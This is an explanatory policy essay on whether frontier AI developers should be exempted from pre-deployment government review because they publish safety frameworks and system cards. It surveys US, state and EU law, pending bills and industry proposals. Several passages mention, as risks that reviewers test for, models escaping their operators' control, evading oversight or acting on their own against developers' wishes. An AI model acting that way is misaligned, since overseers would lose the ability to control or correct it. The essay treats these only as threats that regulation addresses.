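# Exempting AI developers from pre-deployment review on the strength of their disclosures and safety frameworks

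## What a pre-deployment review is and what an exemption would waive

In a pre-deployment review, a government body, or someone acting for it, examines an AI model before the developer releases it. These reviews cover frontier models, which are general-purpose systems at or near the highest level of capability. Laws usually identify them by the computing power used to train them. Reviewers look for abilities that people could misuse to do great harm, such as helping with a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks, and for signs that a model might escape its operators' control. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has agreements to test models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington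 think tank CSIS.

The same companies publish a good deal about how they handle these dangers, and some people think a developer that publishes enough should be exempt from review. Views fall into roughly three camps. The first would replace official approval with disclosure altogether. The second would exempt firms whose records outsiders have verified. The third would review every frontier model, whoever made it.

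### Notice, testing and permission

Suppose a company has trained a model and plans to release it. If no rule applies, the company's own staff test the model, its executives decide whether the results are good enough, and the government learns of the release when everyone else does.

A duty to notify changes little of this. The company tells an agency that the model is coming, and perhaps how much computing power the training took. Officials can ask questions, or warn the people who run hospitals and power grids. But they haven't seen the model, and the company can still release it on the planned date.

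A duty to submit to testing involves officials much more closely. The company now gives government evaluators access to the model on 30 January, and they spend a month trying to make it do dangerous things. Suppose they find that it can turn a list of known software flaws into a working attack on a hospital's records. The company hears about this before release and would be foolish to ignore it, but if the law requires only testing, the company still decides whether to release the model.

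When permission is required, the government makes that decision. Under a licensing regime, the company may not release the model, or in some versions operate at all, until an official agrees. The American AI Security Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, comes close to this. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more. Release would generally depend on the developer carrying out the agency's recommendations, but if the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The company in the example could therefore plan to release its model on 1 March, or 31 March at the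 latest, unless the NSA wanted something fixed.

What an exemption waives therefore depends on the rule behind it. A company exempted from a notice requirement avoids filing a form. If it is exempted from testing, the government loses its only first-hand evidence about the model and has to rely on what the company wrote. If it is exempted from a permission requirement, the government also loses the chance to block the model before release, and the company can decide when to release it. People who argue about "exemption from review" often don't say which of these they mean, though an exemption from giving notice is much easier to justify than an exemption from needing permission.

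### What developers publish

Two documents do most of the work in any argument for exemption. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. One official list of what belongs in a framework comes from the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that has not become law. Under that bill a framework has to cover:

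- the thresholds at which the developer treats a capability as a possible source of catastrophe, and how it assesses whether a model has reached them
- how the results bear on the decision to release the model or to use it inside the company
- the use of third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
- security for the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts and that anyone needs in order to run a copy
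- the handling of serious incidents
- the internal governance that is supposed to make people follow the framework, and the criteria for updating it

The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Most harms that people complain about in AI products, such as bias or bad medical advice, fall well outside this definition.

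A system card is the report a developer publishes with a particular model. In the FRONTIER Act, a similar document is called a "transparency report". The transparency report would contain the model's release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions. It would also cover each assessment of catastrophic risk the developer carried out under its framework, the results, and how much any third party was involved.

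The framework covers the whole company and stays in place between releases, while a system card covers one model. A reader can compare the two to judge whether the company did what it promised. But the same company writes both, and it may redact passages to protect trade secrets or security (under the bill, the full version would still go to the Commerce Department). Both documents are self-reported until people outside the company check them. Outsiders can test the model themselves, which is called an external evaluation, or conduct an audit to determine whether the company did what its framework or the law requires.

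A pre-deployment review also lets someone other than the developer examine the model before release, while the developer can still change it easily. The bill, by contrast, allows a developer to publish the transparency report "before, or concurrently with" the release. If the system card appears at the same time as the model, outsiders can't spot gaps in the testing until the public is already using the model.

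### Grounds for exemption and kinds of relief

Four grounds for exemption come up in laws and proposals, and they have little to do with one another.

An issuer-based exemption depends on who the developer is and how it behaves. The term comes from securities law, where a firm that sells its own securities is called the issuer. A developer could qualify, for example, by publishing a good framework or by going several years without a serious incident. One concern is that the developer's next model may be unlike its earlier ones.

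A model-based exemption applies regardless of who developed the model. A model might qualify because its training used little computing power, or because tests show that it is no better than models already in public use. Under Article 52 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, a developer whose model crosses the Act's computing threshold can argue that the model, because of its particular characteristics, does not pose the risks the threshold is meant to identify.

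An exemption for small firms doesn't reward conduct, though it can look issuer-based because size is a fact about the developer. A small company gets relief because compliance is expensive, even if the company is careless. American bills rely heavily on size. The office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who introduced the FRONTIER Act, describes requirements tiered by developer size.

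The last ground is the form of release. Some rules are lighter for open-weight models, whose weights anybody can download. The AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from part of its paperwork, unless the models pose what it calls systemic risk. The argument for lighter rules is that many outsiders can inspect an open model and find its flaws. The argument against them is that a developer can't take the weights back once people have copied them, so a reviewer's last chance to prevent harm is before release.

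Relief also varies in degree. A full exemption lets the developer skip the review. An agency might instead give the developer a lighter review, running fewer tests or reading the developer's own results instead of repeating them, or a faster one, taking, say, ten days instead of thirty. Under a presumption of compliance, the authorities assume that a developer who follows a recognised standard has met the law, and the burden of proof falls on anyone who disagrees. A safe harbour protects a firm from liability or penalties if it meets stated conditions. The FRONTIER Act contains a small safe harbour within its ban on knowingly false statements in developers' transparency reports, which would exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

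An exemption removes the review entirely, while a safe harbour keeps it and changes what happens to the firm afterwards. A faster review still lets evaluators examine the model themselves. Excusing a developer because it publishes frameworks and system cards is about the hardest version to defend, because it waives the whole review on the basis of facts about the developer. Someone who rejects that proposal could still accept a ten-day review for a firm with a clean record.

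### What the law requires in December 2026

No US federal law requires frontier AI developers to get approval before releasing a model. *Executive Order 14409* (2026), published in the Federal Register, instead invites them to submit models for government review before release. President Trump signed it on 2 June 2026, after Anthropic had restricted the release of its Mythos model because of the model's ability to find software vulnerabilities. While the order was being prepared, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, described a process in which models are "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". According to CSIS, the administration then settled for a voluntary process. An earlier draft reportedly gave the government up to 90 days with a model; TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* puts the final figure at up to 30.

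Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The NSA determines whether a model qualifies, according to the legal commentary site Just Security. The agencies then had to design a framework through which a developer may voluntarily give the government early access to a covered model. Because the level is based on cyber capability, a model that was unusually helpful with pathogens but mediocre at hacking would seem not to be covered.

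TechTarget describes the 30 days as a period before release. MeriTalk says the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, which would put the review earlier and leave a further stage before public release. The order expressly rules out using the framework as a basis for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

The administration finished the framework in early August and briefed companies on it privately. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the White House had no plan to release it. The public still hadn't seen it by 13 October, when policy analyst Adam Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) listed which models it covers among the things that remained unclear. The order provided for a secret benchmarking process,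 and there are decent reasons to keep test questions secret. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have officials keep the tests classified but publish a computing or capability threshold, so that developers would at least know whether they were under review.

The most important exemption in current American practice is for open-weight models, and the public knows about it only from press reports. The reports disagree, and outsiders cannot tell which is right because the framework's text is secret. Gizmodo's *While AI Keeps Going Rogue, Trump’s Safety Theater Makes No Sense*, relying on the Wall Street Journal, reported that the framework applies only to developers of proprietary models and exempts developers of open ones. Axios gives a narrower account, in which the framework states that nothing in it restricts open models once they have been released. A developer that plans to publish its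 weights next month is exempt on Gizmodo's account. On Axios's account, the government could still ask to see the model before release, but the framework would not restrict it afterwards.

People also disagree about how voluntary the scheme is in practice. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that it is voluntary in name only. A source told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". Companies had a new reason to want this after 12 June, when the government used export controls to cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. Security executives who spoke to TechTarget expected customers to add to the pressure, because a vendor whose model has been through a federal review can say so when it bids for a contract. If they are right, some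 developers may not want an exemption even if the government offers one. Unlike under a licensing system, though, a company can legally release a model without taking part, and the published accounts of the framework don't describe a penalty for doing so.

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its commitments on controls and audits for frontier models are also voluntary, as the law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

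Some states impose binding duties on AI developers, mostly to disclose information. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers of such models must publish a transparency report by the time they release a new one. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework, follow it, and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Developers must report serious incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act has much the same structure, but it allows 72 hours for incident reports and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 is the only one of the three laws that requires third-party audits, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

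California and New York both nearly required outside checks. According to CSIS, a duty to hire an outside evaluator was added to SB 53 in July 2025 but dropped from the final text, and a similar duty in the first version of RAISE was removed after fierce opposition. In both states, developers now only have to disclose whether they used a third party. None of the three laws requires developers to submit a model to a state official for testing before release.

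The European Union has the strongest powers, but even there a developer can release a model without waiting for approval. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk once its training passes 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Californian figure, and the European Commission can designate smaller models too. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by deliberately attacking it, to reduce the risks it finds, to report serious incidents and to keep the model secure. CSIS concludes that the European regime covers more models and a wider range of harms than any American state law.

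The Act stands apart in the enforcement powers it gives the Commission. Articles 91 to 93 allow the Commission to demand documents, to evaluate a model itself or through independent experts it appoints, and to require the developer to add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these powers. The Commission has to decide to use them, however, and no article delays a model's release while it decides.

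No enacted law in the United States or the European Union appears to excuse a developer from government review because it publishes a safety framework. Such an exemption would have little to waive, since no AI law in either place requires routine review before every frontier release. In California and New York, publishing the framework is itself the legal duty, so it can't also exempt a developer from a heavier one. The closest arrangement is in the EU, where developers may rely on an official code of practice to show that they meet their Article 55 duties. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter commits to a framework and to a report on each model for the Commission's AI Office. Signing makes compliance easier to prove, but the Commission keeps its power to access and test the model.

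### The bills before Congress

An exemption would matter only if Congress required pre-deployment review, and the most prominent federal bill on frontier safety, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), doesn't quite do that. The bill grew out of a 269-page discussion draft from Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, who introduced it on 23 July 2026 with supporters from both parties. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and sort developers into tiers, with each tier carrying the duties of those below it.

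| Tier | Who falls into it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a transparency report by the day of release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development | Publish and follow a framework; undergo a yearly audit; register with the Under Secretary; report regularly on risks from internal use |
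| Very large frontier developer | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development | Retain a licensed independent verification organisation, which reports at least every six months |

A developer has to pass both the revenue test and the spending test to move up a tier. A laboratory that had raised and spent $3 billion on a frontier model but had not yet sold anything would therefore stay in the bottom tier, with no duty to write a framework or hire an auditor, even if its model were as capable as any on the market. The bill lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

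The outside auditor reports each year on whether the company followed its own framework. The independent verification organisation, a private body with a government licence, must judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, which under the bill means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is closer to a review than anything in SB 53. But the verifier works to its own timetable, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes no requirement that a developer wait for the verifier's report before releasing a model.

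One provision is a registration requirement, though it resembles a licence. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement consists of names, addresses, owners and contact details, and the provision gives the Under Secretary no ground for rejecting a complete one.

Under a separate part of the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use on finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only on a fresh finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at any hearing. A verifier that found such a risk would have 72 hours to refer it. Trahan's summary describes this as the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds, which would prevent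 other agencies from imposing such restrictions themselves.

As introduced, the bill would also bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in transparency, auditing and incident reporting, a provision aimed at the laws in California, New York and Illinois. It is hard to tell from that list whether a state could still require approval before release. Congress has declined to override the states before. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

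Trahan has since changed her position. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that her new section-by-section summary, dated 19 November, would keep more protective state laws and override only weaker ones, "to create a federal floor". No bill text had followed by 26 November. The rewrite would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

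Gottheimer and Lawler's bill would impose the mandatory NSA review. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would allow the Department of Homeland Security to order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz also have a draft bill.

The midterm elections of November 2026 changed the odds for all of these. Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate by Lau and colleagues' count, and the new Congress meets in January. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse, so H.R. 9925 would have to be reintroduced. The new majorities probably favour stricter rules, but they fall short of the 60 votes most legislation needs in the Senate and well short of the two-thirds needed to override a Trump veto. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*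 (2026), sees openings for bipartisan bills but considers their scope and timing uncertain.

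## The case for disclosure in place of approval

Supporters of disclosure want the law to make the largest AI developers publish how they look for catastrophic risks and what they find, but to leave release decisions to the companies. One of their arguments is that publication informs more people. When an agency reviews a model in private, hardly anyone but its officials learns what the model can do, whereas a published system card reaches hospital security staff, biologists, reporters and rival laboratories on the same day. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice the harm a technology does, and concludes that policy should often put disclosure to the public first.

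Disclosure also takes little time. A developer can publish the card on the day it releases the model, without waiting for official approval. Companies already write much of the material for their own use. In its response to a draft of the California report, Anthropic called transparency "low-cost, high-impact".

Supporters add that the science is too young for fixed rules. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) presented disclosure as an interim step while governments, companies and academics worked out safety standards and testing methods, which the company expected to take "months to years". If Congress had written a list of required tests into law that year, developers might still be running them long after the tests had become outdated. A company can revise its own framework in a week. In explaining its endorsement of California's SB 53, Anthropic praised the law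 for preserving this flexibility, though it would also let a company weaken its framework.

Another argument for disclosure is that regulators may lack the skill to approve models. An official who grants or refuses permission has to decide how much risk is acceptable and whether a particular model exceeds it. Nobody has an accepted way to measure whether a model might escape its operators' control, and most of the people who could invent one work for the developers. An unskilled agency could hold back a harmless model or, worse, approve a dangerous one and give the public false confidence. This is a good argument against giving an agency the final decision today, but a weaker one against letting it test models, since its staff would acquire the skill by testing. Most readers of a system card are also even less able than officials to tell whether the developer ran the right tests.

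### Opposing a licence and opposing a veto

Some supporters of disclosure reject licensing outright. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), a draft statute, would have Congress declare that tort law is "better suited than static regulations or licensure" to govern a fast-changing technology. Tort law allows people to sue whoever harmed them through carelessness, so a developer could be sued after a dangerous release but would not need permission beforehand. Coleman (2026), in slides for a Kentucky legislative committee, advised lawmakers to avoid special regimes for AI and rely on existing law, such as the laws against fraud and defamation.

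Others accept government testing but would not give the tester a veto. OpenAI took this position in June 2026, and the two groups turned out to differ little. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Dean Ball's reaction to the proposal: "This seems reasonable!" Ball thought that testing by a civilian agency, mostly without classified material, would keep the process from becoming a licensing regime. He worried more about the June executive order because it made the process classified.

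A committed opponent of licensing could accept a mandatory test that can't block deployment. Someone who objects mainly to the veto has no strong reason to exempt well-behaved developers from such a test.

### What developers would publish and what they would be spared

Anthropic's two-page *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, released in July 2025, would cover only companies above some combination of thresholds for computing power, computing cost, test performance, revenue and research spending. Anthropic suggested thresholds of about $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* (2025).

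Before releasing a model, a covered company would have to write and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and name a corporate officer responsible for it. The company would publish the framework and certify that it had followed it. It would also publish a system card with each new model or substantial new capability. It could redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it briefly identified and justified each omission.

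No outsider would have to see the model before release or audit the company afterwards. Enforcement would rest on a ban on intentionally false or materially misleading statements about compliance. The attorney general could seek civil penalties for material violations, but the company would have 30 days to correct them. Suppose a company releases a model on 1 March with a card that omits a required test result, and the attorney general complains the same day. The company could apparently correct the card by 31 March and pay no penalty, though the public would have used the model for a month.

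The proposal defines catastrophic risk as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, along with models that do serious harm by acting on their own against the wishes of their developers and users. This definition does not seem to cover a person who deliberately uses a model to break into a power company's network. The gap became more obvious in 2026, when fear of this kind of hacking led the White House to act.

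Ball's draft would require a more detailed framework from any developer that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over 36 months. The developer would have to publish its thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the conditions under which it would stop training or deploying a model. It would also have to explain how far outsiders could reproduce its tests, how it handles risks from using models internally, and which executives are accountable. Developers with at least 25 million monthly users and products that minors might foreseeably use would also have to publish a "model spec" describing how they intend the model to behave. But the draft does not separately require developers to publish a system card with each release. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, would enforce these duties.

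The same draft would bar states for three years from imposing new duties on developers in four areas, one of which is disclosure, including of safety assessments. The developer would therefore be exempt from new state disclosure duties as well as from federal licensing. It could still be sued, and courts would consider how it had distributed the model and who controlled the model when the harm occurred, but the draft creates no new defence.

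The RISE Act of 2025, a bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming, would offer AI developers a safe harbour from some civil suits in exchange for disclosure. It concerns AI tools that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use in their work. A developer that published a technical summary of its model and a specification of the model's intended behaviour would be protected from suits over the tool's errors, but not from suits over reckless or deliberate misconduct. The bill does not address review before release.

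The bill also conflicts with Ball's approach, which depends on lawsuits to punish careless developers. If a developer needs no approval before deployment and faces no lawsuits afterwards, it has much less reason to act on what it publishes.

### OpenAI's test without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) goes well beyond disclosure. It proposes a federal law that would require frameworks, transparency reports, yearly independent audits, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. The law would override state laws on the same risks. Congress would give CAISI a permanent legal basis, more money, faster hiring and access to classified computing facilities. Once CAISI had enough expertise, developers would have to put their most capable models through a CAISI evaluation before public release.

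The evaluators would examine the model's capabilities, its safeguards and the risks of the system as the company planned to deploy it. They would recommend changes but could not approve or block the release. The developer would decide whether to release the model and would have to publish the findings and its response to them. Congress would also set a deadline for the evaluation. If CAISI missed it because it lacked enough staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

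Suppose Congress has chosen a deadline of 30 days, and the company from the earlier example hands over its model on 30 January and plans to release it on 1 March. In the third week, CAISI discovers that the model can attack a hospital's records and recommends that the company block such requests. The company may disagree, release the model unchanged on 1 March, and publish both the warning and its reasons for ignoring it. If three other laboratories also submitted models in January and CAISI hasn't started on this one, the company can still release it on 1 March, but it will have no finding to publish.

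A developer would find it uncomfortable to ignore a published warning. OpenAI wants liability rules without "blanket safe harbors", so people harmed by the model could presumably show a court what CAISI had told the company. OpenAI would also bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not gone through a recognised evaluation. The blueprint bases its limits on the model. CAISI would test only the most capable systems, and the rules would define when an updated version needed another evaluation. Developers would not be exempt because they had good frameworks or clean records.

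The most detailed criticism is Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a provision-by-provision commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology that borrows OpenAI's title. Khan argues that the requirement binds developers only to the extent that CAISI has capacity, because they get permission automatically when the agency is busiest. An early draft of Obernolte and Trahan's bill implied about $100 million a year for CAISI. Khan thinks the computing for tests is comparatively cheap and that it is harder to pay for experts whom the AI companies also want to hire. Khan would either match CAISI's funding to the number of evaluations or replace automatic permission with a time-limited extension.

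The point about deadlines applies beyond OpenAI. Even Gottheimer and Lawler's stricter bill would let the developer go ahead if the government missed the deadline. Any deadline firm enough to reassure developers creates this problem. An extension would give evaluators more time, but an understaffed agency could miss the extended deadline too.

Khan also doubts that publicity and liability are enough for the worst cases. They may work for most risks, but a lawsuit cannot undo a biological attack, and publishing a warning doesn't prevent the release the evaluators warned against. Khan credits the design with avoiding a single government censor, but worries about the timing. Congress could override state laws immediately, while CAISI might need years to develop its tests, which would leave a period with neither state rules nor working federal ones.

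Mowshowitz thinks the missing veto matters less than it seems. If an evaluation produced truly alarming results, he expects that national security officials would act with or without specific authority, and that the major laboratories would cooperate. Something like this happened within weeks of OpenAI's 2 June proposal for a reviewer without a veto. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI announced on 26 June that it was starting GPT-5.6 with a limited preview for a small group of partners, at the government's request. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called this "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

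This episode weakens the case for denying officials a formal veto. They already have other means of pressure, such as the export controls they had just used against Anthropic. A legal power with published standards and a right of appeal might restrain them more than informal pressure does.

Anthropic has since moved away from relying on disclosure. Khan reports that eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which the government could block or reverse deployments that failed. Anthropic had described disclosure as an interim step, and eleven months later it seems to have decided that this stage was ending.

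### Trust but verify

People on several sides of this argument can find support in the California report. Governor Gavin Newsom requested it in September 2024, the same month he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill on frontier models. In it, Bommasani and colleagues favoured required disclosure and summed up their approach as "trust but verify".

The report gives two reasons for verification. The first is that a developer may not tell everything it knows. Energy companies, for example, understood more about their products' effect on the climate than they shared with policymakers, and the report argues that independent risk assessment could have given governments better evidence. The second is that a developer can't disclose what it doesn't know, and with a technology this new, no single company will find all the risks. Outside researchers number in the thousands, come from more varied backgrounds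 and have no commercial stake in the result. Many companies' terms of service prohibit the research these outsiders would need to do, so the report recommends legal protection for researchers who test models in the public interest.

The report therefore gives little support to relying on disclosure alone. Bommasani and colleagues call transparency "often insufficient" without ways of checking it. They do not recommend requiring official permission either, and they take no position on any particular bill. Much of the checking they describe could happen after release. They do suggest that states could draw on federal AI institutions to run standardised evaluations, and that some information might go only to a government agency or a certified auditor.

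California followed about half of this advice. SB 53 requires disclosure and protects whistleblowers, but it doesn't require an outside evaluation. Exempting a developer from review in exchange for disclosure would depart further from the report's reasoning, because the government would give up a way to check what the developer discloses.

### Free speech and prior restraint

American opponents of licensing also have a constitutional argument. The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are government bans on speech before it occurs. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart asked whether publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation. If releasing a model is like publishing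 a book, requiring developers to get permission first looks a lot like censorship.

The comparison is disputed. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) gives two reasons for treating AI output as protected speech. The first is that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source. The second is that developers exercise editorial control when they select training data and design guardrails. Barthold argues that *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media, protects choices of this kind.

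In TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* (2026), Barthold argues that most current proposals would fail in court. His examples, though, are bans on AI companions for minors and on expert advice from AI, which restrict what a model may tell people. A review that checks whether a model can help with pathogens or network attacks has a narrower target, so the objection to those bans doesn't automatically defeat it.

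Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, concludes that the First Amendment may give models some protection without ruling out regulation. Much depends on how the review procedure is designed. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a licensing body to decide promptly, justify any refusal and allow quick review by a court. Other decisions require clear standards, so that an official can't refuse on a whim. Courts are more lenient with rules that apply regardless of what a speaker says, and they have upheld restrictions aimed at what software does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court upheld an order against distributing code that unlocked copy-protected DVDs.

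This reasoning applies fairly well to testing whether a model can break into a network, but less well to testing whether it gives good advice on making a weapon, because the evaluators have to judge the text itself. A court might then apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The government could still win. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways of resolving disputes, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. But no Supreme Court decision settles whether AI output is speech, and Mark's paper carries a notice describing it as a starting point.

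On this reasoning, the deadline in Gottheimer and Lawler's bill would help the bill in court, even though it weakens the review in the way Khan describes. Secret standards would hurt a mandatory scheme, since developers couldn't know what they had to do to pass. The Center for American Progress fears that an administration working in secret could demand changes to models' outputs as a condition of release, which is the kind of abuse the rule against prior restraints exists to prevent. OpenAI's design avoids most of the difficulty because officials could delay a release for a fixed period but never refuse it.

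Disclosure laws face a First Amendment challenge of their own, because a law that makes a company publish something compels speech. FIRE (2026), a free-speech organisation, opposes mandatory labels and disclaimers on AI-generated expression for this reason. As Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain, the outcome of a case often turns on which test the court applies:

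- The most lenient test, from a case called *Zauderer*, allows the government to require factual, uncontroversial statements in commercial speech if they reasonably relate to a substantial public interest and aren't unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws survive it.
- The *Central Hudson* test, also for commercial speech, requires a law to advance a substantial interest directly and to go no further than necessary.
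- Strict scrutiny applies to most other laws that dictate what someone must say, and laws rarely survive it.

xAI has already sued over AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal declined to suspend the law while the case continued. But he applied the *Central Hudson* test instead of the more lenient one, and warned that xAI might have "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later. The company's appeal was pending in June.

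Licensing still faces a heavier presumption against it than disclosure does, but safety frameworks could be harder to defend than summaries of training data. The federal appeals court hearing xAI's case has blocked a California law that required online services to report on the risks their products posed to children, partly because it made companies give opinions about what was harmful. A test score in a system card is a fact, but a framework that explains why the remaining risk of a catastrophe is acceptable comes closer to an opinion. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts tied to the product rather than judgements. Lawmakers who followed that advice strictly would get the test scores but might not get the company's explanation of why it thought those scores were good enough to release the model.

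## The case for exempting developers with a proven record

People who find disclosure too weak may still doubt that officials need to examine every model from every company, and may prefer to judge the developer instead. A firm that had tested its models honestly for years, and whose work outsiders had checked, could then release its next model without a review. Two writers have made the fullest argument for judging firms, though they did not propose this exemption.

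### Why regulate the firm

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a law on frontier AI should apply to large developers and put less weight on particular models or uses. Their sample wording covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to spend that much in the current one.

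One argument for the exemption is that computing thresholds pick out the wrong models. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That same month OpenAI released o1, which gets better answers by using more computing power on each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many larger models at mathematics and coding, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

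They also point to dangers that tests of individual models would miss. A foreign government might steal a powerful training method from a company that guarded it badly. A developer might quietly abolish the internal body meant to catch such failures. Or it might own two models, a highly capable agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model trained on that knowledge. Each could pass a test alone, but the two could still be dangerous together.

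Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers, and write that "there is no such thing as a safe model per se". Regulators can approve drugs one by one because a drug rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory. With banking, they supervise the bank itself, since a safe product can become dangerous overnight if the bank's procedures fail.

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) reach a compatible view for different reasons. They assume that regulators are better at judging whether a developer's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules, and that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices. But they also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public's, so they want regulators and third parties to closely monitor how developers comply.

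Neither paper argues for exempting any developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to cover the largest developers but take no position on how strict it should be. They list options ranging from disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face. A company with good procedures can't cite their paper as grounds for an exemption.

### From regulating firms to exempting them

An advocate of exemption has to make several further claims, including that supervising the firm can replace examining the model. If officials inspected a developer's security, staff vetting and testing all year, an extra month with each new model might add little. This is plausible, but no federal law provides for that supervision. Even with it, an inspector who confirmed that a company had run its biology tests might not know whether the tests were any good. The example of the two models shows that a model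 review can miss things, but that isn't evidence that inspecting the firm would catch what a model review finds.

The case also assumes that outsiders can tell a careful developer from a lucky one. Serious incidents are rare and each developer releases only a few frontier models, so a clean record is weaker evidence of care than it seems. If every release carried a one-in-ten chance of a serious incident, a developer would still have a 28% chance of getting through twelve releases without one (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28). To show with 95% confidence that the chance per release was below 1%, it would need about 300 similar releases without a serious incident.

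A better record would consist of comparisons between the developer's own test results and what outsiders found in the same models. Each model yields dozens of these comparisons, which show whether the developer tests thoroughly enough and reports what it finds. But officials can make them only after reviewing several of the developer's models. On this view, a developer earns its exemption by going through reviews, not just by publishing system cards.

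Advocates of the exemption must also claim that a reviewer would find little that a careful firm had missed. Careful firms presumably miss fewer dangers, but the ones they miss are those their staff didn't think of, and outsiders are most useful for finding these.

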